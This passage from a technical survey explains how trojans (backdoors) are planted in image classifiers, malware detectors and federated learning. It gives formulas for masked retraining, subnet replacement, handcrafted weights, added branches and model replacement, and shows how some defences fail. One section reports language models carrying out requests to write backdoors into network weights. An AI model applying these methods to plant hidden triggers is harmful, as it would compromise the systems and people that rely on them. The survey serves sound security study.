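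A careful developer might notice the losses of about three points in three of the models. Liu and colleagues say the attack takes less than a day, but their timings for the face model add up to more than three and a half days on a laptop, nearly all of it spent making substitute pictures. That is still little effort for an attacker targeting a particular model.

In the face model, the attack succeeded less often when the trigger was less visible. With an opaque trigger, the model gave the target label to 98.8% of triggered pictures from the original data. This fell to 86.8% at 30% transparency and 36.2% at 70%, while clean accuracy stayed near 72%. A watermark spread across the whole picture succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a compact logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest response in each region and so tend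 to drop a thinly spread signal.

In an earlier, failed attempt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the face model on public photographs with the trigger added, without making substitute pictures. The trigger then worked on 99% of the public photographs but on only 36% of photographs of people the model already knew. The L_poison term of the mixed loss had included none of those people, so the network had not been trained to override its strong existing responses to them.

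Liu and colleagues argue that an arbitrary trigger is unlikely to work in this setting, and that the attacker must compute one from the model. Wei and colleagues' later results on Android models cast doubt on this, because a plain white square worked well once they had collected real pictures of the right kind. A computed trigger may matter mainly when the attacker cannot find suitable pictures.

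Liu and colleagues found one possible warning sign. The original face model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly across the people it was trained to recognize, while the trojaned model's were concentrated on the target label. If this pattern appears on clean pictures alone, a developer could look for it without knowing the trigger, but Liu and colleagues do not specify which pictures they counted.

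### Updates to malware detectors

The closest study of poisoned updates themselves comes from outside image classification. In *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023), D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked the update process of MalConv and AvastNet, two convolutional networks that read a program's raw bytes and classify it as malicious or benign. Malware changes over time, so antivirus companies have to keep retraining their detectors, much as the sign classifier's developer retrains to handle drift.

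The team, mostly at the Politecnico di Milano, first trained each detector on 250,000 malicious and 250,000 benign programs, with malware from 2015 to 2017. They then fine-tuned it on about 32,000 of each, with malware from 2018. The attacker wanted malware with the trigger to pass as benign, and hid the trigger in unused space between parts of the program file or at the end of the file so that the program still ran.

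The simplest trigger was a fixed string of bytes. The attacker added it to malware and labelled the files benign, which researchers call a *dirty-label* attack. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes this as the most common way to insert a trojan. D'Onghia and colleagues gave the attacker control over when training stopped, and tried two rules. The progressive rule continued until L_poison stopped falling. The conservative rule stopped as soon as the detector began to miss more ordinary malware than the old version had. About 30% of the data was poisoned, and the best triggers gave these results:

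| Stopping rule | Detector | Triggered malware missed | Accuracy on clean files | Old version | Honest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | AvastNet | 90% | 87% | 91% | 98% |
| Progressive | MalConv | 91% | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Conservative | AvastNet | 82% | 92% | 91% | 98% |
| Conservative | MalConv | 79% | 94% | 95% | 96% |

A company that compared the new AvastNet with the old one would see a one-point gain under the conservative rule and might release the update. An update trained on clean data would have gained seven points. The company could discover the shortfall only by training a second update on data it trusted.

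Most outsiders cannot choose the labels. In a *clean-label* attack, every poisoned file keeps its correct label, so the attacker puts the trigger into benign programs and hopes the detector learns to associate the trigger with "benign". The attack mostly failed when the trigger was made of fixed bytes. AvastNet missed at most 39.4% of triggered malware, with a 2,000-byte trigger, and the miss rate rose and fell erratically as the team added more poisoned files. MalConv never missed more than 8.5%.

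The worked example suggests a reason. A picture that already shows a speed-limit sign would have a loss of only 0.046 with the sticker added, because the network recognises the sign without it. With so little loss to reduce, the gradient hardly strengthens the link between the sticker and the label. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the pooling layers discard the weak features the trigger produces.

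### The latent trigger

Their improved attack addresses both problems. The *latent trigger* is a set of unusually high values in the detector's pooling layer, which many different byte strings can produce. The attacker picks some features at random and, for each feature i, sets the value:

T_i = max(M_i, G_i) + δ

M_i and G_i are the feature's average values on malicious and benign programs, and δ is a small positive number. The layer keeps only the largest value of each feature, so it is likely to keep a value above both averages. A search then finds bytes that produce these values in a particular file. The bytes differ from file to file, so a scan for one repeated string would not find them.

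The attacker prefers to poison the data with benign programs that the current detector wrongly flags as malware, because once their labels are corrected, they produce a large loss for the detector to learn from. The company has a strong reason to collect these files and correct their labels. Poisoning with ordinary benign files also worked, but took slightly more files.

When the attacker knew MalConv's weights, 32 poisoned files in the retraining data were enough to make all 4,000 triggered malware samples in the test pass as benign. D'Onghia and colleagues describe those files as 0.1% of a 32,000-file update set, but the share is about 0.05% if both malicious and benign files are counted.

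The attack was much weaker without the weights. An attacker who knew only the architecture trained a copy of the detector on other malware and used it to compute the trigger. With that trigger, 32% of samples passed. An attacker who also had a fifth of the original training data reached 38%. The paper gives the poison ratios in these two cases as 9% and 3%, or 45,000 and 15,000 files, which fits the original training set of 500,000 files. The same numbers of files would be about 70% and 23% of the size of the 64,000-file update set, so both attacks were larger than the paper's percentages suggest.

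D'Onghia and colleagues removed the fixed-byte trojans by retraining on a small clean dataset. They then tried two published defences against the latent trigger. STRIP mixes a suspicious input with clean ones and checks whether the output stays unusually stable, which would suggest that a trigger is controlling it. The results for triggered and clean files overlapped too much to separate them. MNTD trains a second classifier to recognise trojaned models from examples. The team trained this classifier on 400 small-scale versions of MalConv, half of them with trojans, and it did little better than random guessing. They suspect that it failed because those examples contained only fixed-byte triggers, so the result is weak evidence about how MNTD would perform with better training examples.

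### TriggerOne

*TriggerOne*, an earlier master's thesis by Di Cesare at the same university, looked at an attacker who downloads a public copy of MalConv, retrains it and republishes it as an improvement. Di Cesare paired each malware sample with a triggered copy labelled benign. In his early attempts, the retrained network let through 46% to 65% of triggered malware. The rate rose to 97% when he placed the trigger at the same position relative to the network's wide filters each time, but he also changed how he computed the trigger, so the placement may not explain the whole increase.

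Di Cesare tried four defences on this model:

- An accuracy check on clean malware favoured the trojaned model, which detected 94% of it against 68% for the original, because retraining had also taught it new kinds of malware.
- Removing the least active neurons left attack success at 96%.
- A search for unusual weights found nothing clearly suspicious.
- Retraining the last two layers on one clean malware collection reduced attack success to 81%.

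The accuracy check left out benign programs, on which accuracy had fallen from 99.9% to 92.7%. The trojaned detector would therefore raise a false alarm on about one benign program in 14, and an antivirus company would probably notice that quickly. The thesis also tests editing the weights directly and replacing a small part of the network, neither of which requires retraining the full model on poisoned data.

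### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What he must know |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker with false labels | Some pictures and their labels | The class names |
| TrojanNN, TriggerOne | The retraining and the release of the finished model | All the weights |
| Fixed bytes with false labels | Labels for about 30% of the data, and the end of training | The model and its training data |
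| Latent trigger | Benign files that the company collects | All the weights, for the 100% result |

The third row's requirement, control over labels and training, is the least realistic for an outsider. D'Onghia and colleagues have in mind a dishonest employee or a supplier, who could often tamper with the finished weights instead. An image contractor who both takes and labels the pictures is a more plausible threat, because he can deliver false labels as part of his normal work.

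Needing to know all the weights is less of an obstacle for an attacker when the model runs on customers' devices. Wei and colleagues extracted working models from published apps, and D'Onghia and colleagues expect that an attacker could do the same with antivirus software. TrojanNN and TriggerOne depend more on getting the altered model accepted. A properly checked signature would prevent that unless the attacker could tamper with the model before it was signed.

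The latent trigger relies on the doubtful assumption that the company will collect the attacker's files, label them as he expects and use them in the next round of fine-tuning. The researchers put the files straight into the update set, so they did not test how many would get through a real company's collection and filtering. They also did not try the method on images.

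## How can a trojan be written directly into an update file?

The attacks on malware detectors relied on the developer's training run to build the trojan. An attacker who can alter the finished file can instead compute the changed weights himself. TrojanNN and the attack on Android models altered finished models by retraining large parts of the network. Other methods change far fewer weights, don't train the victim's network, or leave its weights alone and add new parts to the graph.

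### Retraining a few chosen weights

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) looked for much smaller changes that would still install a trojan. Their attacker overwrites weights in the memory of a running program, but the method produces a weight delta, which could also go into an update file.

They call the method *masked retraining*. The attacker copies a fifth of his clean examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the target label. Training on the combined set gives the mixed loss described earlier, with one altered example in six. Before training, he computes the gradient of this loss for every weight, averaged over the whole set. If weight i has gradient g_i and moves by a small amount Δ_i, the loss changes by about g_i·Δ_i. Moving a weight with a gradient of 5 by 0.01 in the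 right direction therefore lowers the loss by about 0.05, while the same move on a weight with a gradient of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.001. The attacker keeps the weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest. Each training step is then:

Δ_new = Δ_old − η(m ⊙ ∇L(θ_old + Δ_old))

The mask m has a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 for each frozen one. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the delta of every frozen weight stays exactly zero.

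Costales and colleagues chose the weights in two ways. The sparse method takes the k weights with the largest gradients in a layer, wherever they are. The contiguous method takes the block of k neighbouring weights whose gradients have the largest sum. They called a patch effective if clean accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points and the trojan worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. These were the smallest effective patches they reported for each of four models:

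| Model | Total weights | Weights changed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered inputs given the attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious-PDF detector | 107,400 | 10, in the first layer | 96.54% | 95.50% | 93.02% |
| Handwritten digits | 3.3 million | 200, in the first and last layers | 99.24% | 98.39% | 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 45.9 million | 1,000, in four layers | 95.01% | 92.15% | 92.79% |
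| Steering angle | 2.1 million | 100, in ten layers | 98.05% | 98.62% | 99.73% |

The CIFAR-10 row is the most informative, because the network is large and the task is not trivial. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as birds, dogs and trucks. The PDF result looks stronger than it is, because 54% of triggered files already counted as successes before the attack. For steering, Costales and colleagues counted any angle within 30 degrees of the desired one as correct. An error that size could take a car off the road, so the 98.62% does not show that the patched model still drove well.

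The CIFAR-10 figure also includes triggered pictures that already showed dogs, the target class. Without them, the attack success rate would be at least 92.0%.

The loss of almost three points in clean accuracy is a bigger problem for the attacker, because a developer might notice it. Larger patches reduced clean accuracy less. With 1,000 weights changed in each layer, clean accuracy was 93.68% and the trojan worked on 98.53% of triggered pictures. But clean accuracy still fell by at least one point with every CIFAR-10 patch, even with 10,000 weights changed per layer.

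The choice of which weights to change mattered less than one might expect. With 250 weights changed in each of the same four layers, the sparse method reached 92.79%, the contiguous method 90.84%, and randomly placed blocks 82.48%. A large network apparently has many sets of weights that could hold a trojan almost as well as the chosen ones.

The attacker doesn't need much data either. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images), patches of 1,000 weights per layer still worked on 93.48% of triggered images, with a clean accuracy of 91.34%. Patches for the digit and steering models were also effective with 1% of their data, while the patch for the PDF detector narrowly missed the threshold. Costales and colleagues add that an attacker can adapt the retraining to evade at least one run-time detector.

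The changes take up very little space. Each weight in the CIFAR-10 network is a 4-byte number, and recording its position among the 45.9 million weights takes another 4 bytes. A delta for 1,000 changed weights therefore takes about 8 KB, while the full model takes 183.5 MB, about 23,000 times as much. If those weights are in contiguous blocks, the delta takes only about 4 KB, because the attacker records one starting position per block.

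### Replacing one path through the network

Masked retraining starts from the victim's own weights. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker does not need those weights if he knows the architecture (the layers, their sizes and how they connect). In *subnet replacement*, he picks one channel (one filter and the map it produces) in each layer, and these channels form a narrow path from the picture to the layer just before the class scores.

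He then trains a tiny separate network of exactly that shape to detect the trigger. Its single output p should be close to 0 for a clean picture and close to some large number a for a triggered one, so the loss is the average over his pictures of:

p(x)² + λ(p(T(x)) − a)²

The constant λ sets how much missed triggers matter compared with false alarms. The attacker needs fairly few clean pictures, and these can be unlabeled because the path only learns to detect whether the trigger is present.

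To install the path, the attacker writes its weights over the ones in the same positions in the victim's file. He sets the connections between the path and the rest of the network to zero, so that neither affects the other. He then connects the path's output to the target class with a weight of 1 and to every other class with a weight of 0.

Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a car, for which a network's scores are 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". The target label is "bird". On the clean picture the path outputs 0, so the scores remain 8 and 2 and the answer is "car". When the trigger is present, the path outputs 20, and this goes only to "bird":

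- car: 8 + 0 = 8
- bird: 2 + 20 = 22

If these were the only two classes, softmax would turn the first pair of scores into a 99.8% probability of "car" and the second into a probability of "bird" above 99.9999%. The attacker didn't need to know the scores of 8 and 2, because the attack works whenever the path's output is larger than the gap between the winning score and the target's score, which is only 6 here.

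Overwriting the path also removes whatever the original channels contributed to the scores, and clean accuracy falls as a result. Qi and colleagues measured the loss on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten copies of each architecture and attacked all ten. For ImageNet, they took one public model of each architecture and placed the path at random ten times. The medians were:

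| Data | Architecture | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The trojan almost always works, but whether it goes unnoticed depends on how wide the network is. VGG-16 has many channels in each layer, and the path takes up less than 0.05% of its capacity. MobileNet-V2 is much smaller, so each channel matters more to its accuracy. The paper's introduction reports smaller accuracy losses for VGG-16, 0.02% on CIFAR-10 and under 1% on ImageNet, but the medians better indicate what an attacker should expect.

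This limits the attack on the kind of device that receives updates. Most of the models that Wei and colleagues extracted from Android apps were versions of MobileNet, and a developer who tested an updated model would almost certainly notice a loss of 9 to 14 points.

The path can also learn to recognise a physical trigger. Qi and colleagues trained it on copies of the trigger with randomly varied brightness, position, angle and size. They then photographed a printed trigger beside or on everyday objects, including a notebook, a T-shirt and a beer glass. The network gave the target label for all 12 photographs they show with the trigger, usually with 100% confidence. They chose these photographs as typical examples and did not report a success rate for physical triggers.

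### Weights set by hand

Masked retraining uses gradient descent on a few of the victim's weights, and subnet replacement uses it on a separate path. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) instead calculate the weights directly. The attacker needs the whole model but only 50 to 250 sample pictures.

A convolutional filter responds strongly to an image patch that matches its weights. Suppose the trigger is a 4-by-4 checkerboard of bright pixels (1) and dark pixels (0), and the attacker writes a filter with +1 where the trigger is bright and −1 where it is dark. The filter's sum is 8 over the trigger and 8 − 8 = 0 over a uniformly bright area. It is also 0 over any straight horizontal or vertical edge, because every row and column of the filter adds up to zero. One filter can therefore distinguish the trigger from much of an ordinary picture.

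The attacker has to put this filter where it will do little harm to accuracy. Hong and colleagues switched off one filter at a time and measured accuracy on sample pictures. For about 90% of filters, accuracy fell by less than 5%. They replaced one to three of these filters in the first layer, then compared the layer's output on clean and triggered pictures and used the difference as the pattern for new filters in the next layer. They repeated this through the last convolutional layer.

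In the fully connected layers, the researchers looked for neurons that the network could do without and that already responded somewhat differently to triggered pictures. They increased the weights into these neurons until the responses to clean and triggered pictures overlapped by less than 1%. They also lowered each neuron's bias so that its output on clean pictures was close to zero, mainly to help the trojan survive later fine-tuning. Finally, they increased the weights from these neurons to the target label's score.

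Hong and colleagues also built the logical operations "and", "or" and "not" from single neurons. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, u + v − 1) from two inputs that are each 0 or 1 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An attacker could in principle use such neurons to make a trojan activate only when two stickers are present at once, or when a sticker is present without some other object.

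They tested the method on digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces, and compared it with ordinary poisoning. Some of the results were:

| Network and data | Trigger | Honest accuracy | Handcrafted: accuracy / attack success | Poisoned: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Checkerboard | 97% | 94% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Fully connected, house numbers | Square | 81% | 81% / 96% | 74% / 93% |
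| Convolutional, house numbers | Random pattern | 89% | 86% / 99% | 89% / 98% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 92% | 91% / 97% | 91% / 98% |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | Watermark | 98% | 99% / 99% | 98% / 97% |

Attack success was at least 96% in every reported case, and clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. However, these figures exclude combinations where the trigger did not suit the data or where both handcrafting and poisoning failed. Hong and colleagues also report results for only one of the four triggers on ResNet18, the deeper of the two networks they used on CIFAR-10.

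On CIFAR-10 and faces, they also adjusted the trigger to make the chosen neurons respond more strongly, much as in TrojanNN. This is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants the trigger to be a particular object, such as a plain yellow sticker. They used the filter-by-filter method, which lets an attacker choose any trigger, only on the simpler tasks.

The advantage over poisoning was clearest when the attacker had little data. On CIFAR-10, the handcrafted attack reached 100% success with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result. The edits took a few minutes for the standard networks and about an hour for the face network.

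### Extra neurons and extra branches

If the update file can carry a new graph, an attacker can add parts to the network without changing any of the original weights. The customer in BadNets would have noticed the extra parts, but they are harder to notice when the developer ships a new graph with each release.

In *PoTrojan* (2018), Zou, Shi and colleagues added one to three neurons to a finished network. They first showed the idea on a toy network that converts four binary digits to a decimal number. The extra neuron adds up the four digits and fires only if the sum is 4, which happens only for 1111. Its connection to the output has a weight of −1, which lowered the network's answer for 1111 from 14.9 to 13.9.

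In a real classifier, the extra neuron adds up the outputs of the layer before it. Let S be the sum for a picture the attacker chooses. The attacker can make a single neuron fire only when the sum equals S, but this requires an unusual activation function. The three-neuron version uses ordinary step functions. One neuron fires if the sum is at least S, another if it is at most S + 0.0001, and the third if both of the others fire.

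The third neuron then has to produce the target label. Let Z_trigger be the list of inputs that the next layer receives for the chosen picture, and Z_target the list it receives for some picture of the target class. The attacker sets the outgoing weights to:

w = Z_target − Z_trigger

When the neuron fires, it adds w to Z_trigger. The next layer then receives exactly the same input as it would for the target picture, so the network's output is also the same.

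Zou and colleagues tried this at every layer of the image networks AlexNet and VGG16, with five different pictures. The added neurons always fired on the chosen picture and never on 1,000 others. The original weights had not changed, so accuracy on clean images could not fall unless the added neurons fired.

The disadvantage is that the trojan responds to one exact picture rather than to a pattern. A sticker on a stop sign looks slightly different in every photograph, so the sum would almost never fall in a range only 0.0001 wide. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only for specific inputs. It might suit an attacker who can submit a digital file, but would be useless against a car's camera.

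Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, removed this restriction by adding a second network that detects the trigger. It has 30,625 weights, about 1% as many as MobileNetV2, and runs beside the original classifier on a copy of the same picture. At each of several scales, it keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the picture, so a small trigger in a corner counts as much as one in the middle. They trained it without the victim's model, using public photographs with five pictures of the trigger pasted in at random sizes and angles.

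A few ordinary arithmetic operations then choose between two outputs. Let f(x) be the original output, o the attacker's fixed output, and s a switch that is 1 if the detector's probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. The final output is:

y = (1 − s)·f(x) + s·o

The switch works like an "if" statement in a program. It has no useful gradient, which would be a problem during training, but the attacker adds it after training.

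Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take photographs of indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and faces, with and without a trigger. The best trigger was an alert icon on a phone screen, which the detector found in 89.3% of the photographs that contained it. It found a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. The abstract gives a "success rate" of 93.5%, but that figure also counts ordinary photographs correctly recognised as having no trigger, so the attack success rate is closer to 89.3%. Wei and colleagues later tested the attack and got a somewhat lower figure.

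On five ImageNet classifiers, the added branch took less than 2 milliseconds per picture and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Adding parts to a small network does less damage than replacing them. MobileNetV2 lost 1.1 points with the added branch, compared with the 13.56 points Qi and colleagues measured when they overwrote part of that architecture.

Li and colleagues attribute the whole loss to false alarms. If that is right, the detector fired on roughly 1% to 2% of ordinary pictures and gave them all the target label. In a balanced test with 1,000 classes, each label should appear about 0.1% of the time, so the target label would appear at least ten times as often as it should. A developer could notice this by counting the labels, without knowing the trigger.

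They also put altered models into 116 Android apps, and 54 of the apps still ran normally. This shows only that those apps accepted the new models, but they also checked the trigger in a few apps. A traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", and a banknote reader for blind users identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. Of the 62 apps that failed, 34 detected the repackaging, which supports the case for signature checks. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, found nothing when it scanned the altered apps.

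### Edits by language models

All these methods require some expertise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could supply it. Wang and colleagues gave five language models the weights of a trained network and a description of the desired trojan. The language models could inspect and change the weights, but had no task data and could not run the network or compute gradients. The researchers tested the edited networks afterwards and gave the language models no feedback.

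There were three networks to edit: a small fully connected one for digits, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model retrained to sort news articles. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the picture or an extra word at the end of the article. On the digit network, all five edits reached 100% attack success with no measurable loss of accuracy. The other results varied much more:

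| Editor | Digits: weights changed | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | News: attack success | News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0 | 1.29% | 91.96% | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
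| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, succeeded on all three. Four edits installed the trojan in the CIFAR-10 network, the case closest to a deployed image classifier. Three of them lowered clean accuracy by between 6 and 22 points, which an ordinary acceptance test would have caught. Astra's edit lowered it by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning the same network on poisoned data reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points and reached 94.58% attack success, so Astra's edit was about as good as the conventional attack.

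Changing fewer weights did not always cause fewer errors on clean pictures. DeepSeek's model changed 29,769 weights in the CIFAR-10 network and Astra changed 83,407, but after DeepSeek's edit the network labelled 24% of clean pictures from other classes as aeroplanes, the target class.

Changing only six weights was enough to insert the trojan in the digit network, but the task was easy because the trigger was always in the same corner, and handwritten digits usually leave the corners dark. Wang and colleagues caution that other triggers or networks may require more changes. Their results show that someone with access to the weights and no training data can sometimes get a working trojan from a written request. The results do not show how often an editor would succeed or refuse, because the researchers lack complete records of repeated attempts.

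### Knowledge, size and visible traces

| Method | What the attacker needs | What changes | What someone inspecting the file could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked retraining | All the weights and some data | As few as 10 to 1,000 weights | Altered values in the original graph |
| Subnet replacement | The architecture and some unlabelled pictures | One channel per layer | A path cut off from the rest by zeros |
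| Handcrafted weights | All the weights and 50 to 250 pictures | A few filters, and neurons in later layers | Altered filters and larger weights in the original graph |
| PoTrojan | All the weights and the chosen picture | One to three added neurons | Neurons missing from the old version |
| DeepPayload | The model file and a few photographs of the trigger | 30,625 added weights and a switch | A second branch from input to output |

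An attacker can often extract the weights from his own copy of the model, so needing them is mainly a problem when the developer keeps releasing updates. Masked retraining produces a patch for one version, and the attacker may have to compute a new patch after the developer fine-tunes the model. A subnet fits any later version with the same architecture, and a DeepPayload branch fits any later version with the same input format. The branch is separate from the original weights, so retraining only those weights would leave it intact.

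The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how easy an edit is to find. DeepPayload adds only a small fraction to the size of most models, but anyone who draws the graph can see a second branch that joins the first at the output. Li and colleagues suggest scanning models for such structures. A subnet leaves the graph unchanged, but a row of zeros around a single channel in every layer would look odd to anyone who examined the weights closely.

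Very large weights are another sign. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a hand-built detector inside a host network that shifts the class scores by one place when the computation runs at a certain numerical precision, and calls such trojans "quite obvious to detect" because of their very large weights. By contrast, the method in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) produces a network that differs from the clean one only in its output layer's weights. Hong and colleagues kept their trojans' weights within each layer's normal range and argue that no defence can catch every trojan of this kind.

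Masked retraining leaves the fewest visible signs in a single file because it keeps the graph and nearly all the original weights. It is easier to notice in a weight delta. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network on poisoned data, more than 99.99% of its weights changed, and legitimate fine-tuning of every layer should change about as many. A delta with only 1,000 entries would therefore stand out from a normal update. But if the same 1,000 changes were combined with a legitimate update, the developer would have to find them among 45.9 million others.

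## What happens when a poisoned update is averaged with honest ones?

So far, each update has come from one developer. In *federated learning*, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of the model on their own data, which stay on their machines. A server then combines their weight deltas into one update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, gives Google's Gboard keyboard as a real example of federated learning. An attacker who controls one participant can submit any delta, but the server averages it with honest ones.

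### Federated averaging

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write one round of averaging as:

G_new = G_old + (η/n) · Σ(L_i − G_old)

G is the joint model's weights, L_i is participant i's weights after local training, and n is the total number of participants. The sum covers only the m participants that the server picked at random for this round. The server's learning rate, η, sets how far the joint model moves. If η = n/m, the new joint model is the average of the m local models.

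In one image experiment, there were 100 participants (n), 10 of them submitted updates each round (m), and the server's learning rate (η) was 1. The server added up the ten updates and divided the total by 100, so each update was scaled down to 1% of its original size in the joint model. An attacker who trains on images containing the trigger and submits the resulting update unchanged achieves little in one round, and later honest updates soon undo it. However, participants go on training the model after its release, so the attacker may get many more chances.

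### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can offset the averaging by enlarging his delta. Suppose he has trained a trojaned model X, starting from the current joint model. He submits:

delta = (n/η) · (X − G_old)

The server multiplies this by η/n, which leaves X − G_old, so the joint model moves to X. The other participants' deltas are added too, but they mostly cancel out once training is nearly finished. This attack is called *model replacement*.

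With n = 100 and η = 1, an attacker who submits a change of 0.2 to one weight raises it by only 0.002. To raise it by 0.2, he must submit 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the server limits the submitted change to 1, the weight rises by only 1/100 = 0.01. He would then need 20 such rounds to reach 0.2, assuming that honest participants did not push the weight back between them.

The image experiment used CIFAR-10 and triggers that were already part of the scene. The attacker wanted the model to label a car as a bird if it was green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. After the attacker took part in a single round, the joint model gave the wrong label to almost 100% of triggered pictures, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. Poisoned training without enlarging the update failed to insert the trojan in one round. The test was narrow, though, because its 1,000 triggered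 pictures were rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs.

When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of participants and enlarging their updates worked as well as controlling 20% without enlarging them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also attacked a word predictor with about 83,000 participants, where eight malicious ones achieved an average success rate of 50%. Ordinary poisoning needed 400 malicious participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all participants (about 2,100) according to its results section.

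Model replacement also worked with a BadNets-style pixel pattern. Ordinary poisoning left the share of triggered pictures labelled "bird" at 10%, the same as the share of birds in the data. But the attacker needed 20,000 clean pictures to train this trojan, while an honest participant had about 500. With fewer than 20,000, the attacker's model labelled most pictures as birds.

Enlarging the poisoned update can also harm ordinary accuracy, because the joint model becomes more like one trained on a single participant's data. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, found that an earlier attack of this kind reduced accuracy by about 21.3% on a loan-prediction task. Their own attack, which changed only neurons that training rarely alters, reduced it by about 4.3%. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax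 Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic than submitting smaller poisoned updates over many rounds.

### Defences at the server

A change of 20 is easy to spot if the other participants submit changes of about 0.02. Most server defences rely on differences of this kind:

| Defence | What the server does | What it assumes about honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit (norm clipping) | Shrinks any delta whose overall size exceeds a limit | Their deltas are small enough to be useful under the limit |
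| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | They are in the majority and roughly agree on each weight |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the k highest and k lowest values for each weight and averages the rest | At most k participants are malicious, and honest values are seldom extreme |
| Krum | Keeps the one delta that is closest to its nearest neighbours | Their deltas lie close together, and the server can estimate the number of attackers |
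| FLAME | Groups participants' models by direction, drops suspicious groups, then limits sizes and adds noise | Their models point in similar directions |
| FLTrust | Compares each delta with one the server trained on its own clean data | Their data resemble the server's |

The size limit S applies to the whole delta. The server replaces each delta Δ with Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is the delta's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). *Multi-Krum* is a version of Krum that averages several selected deltas.

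Suppose four honest participants submit changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 for one weight, and an attacker submits 20. The mean is about 4.0, the median is 0.02, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is about 0.023. The median and trimmed mean both remove nearly all of the attack's effect, but the trimmed mean would have been 0.020 without the attacker, so it has still moved slightly. The attacker could have moved it just as far by submitting 0.04, which hardly looks suspicious, and can do this every time the server picks him.

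*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) notes that the guarantees for such methods hold only when the number of malicious participants is bounded. The methods also assume that honest models stay within a bounded region around the joint model, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues describe in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*. This assumption fits poorly with the purpose of federated learning, which is to learn from people whose data differ. The only participant with pictures of snow-covered signs may submit an unusual delta, and a server that discards it loses what the model could have learned about snow. With no attacker present, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor reached 16.2% accuracy when trained with a median and 19.3% with plain averaging.

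### Tests against trojans

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, tested many attacks and defences under common settings. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker controlled 10 of 100 participants, and the server picked ten participants per round. The trigger was a fixed 5-by-5 pattern. In one version, malicious participants enlarged their updates and attacked in a single round. In the other, they submitted updates of normal size whenever the server picked them, over 300 rounds. The attack success rates were:

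| Server's method | Enlarged updates, one round | Normal-sized updates, many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Size limit | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

The size limit and the trimmed mean stopped the enlarged updates but not the patient attack, while Krum did the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum favoured the enlarged updates because they were close to each other, even though they were far from the honest ones. But on handwritten characters, Krum reduced the same attack to 0.6%.

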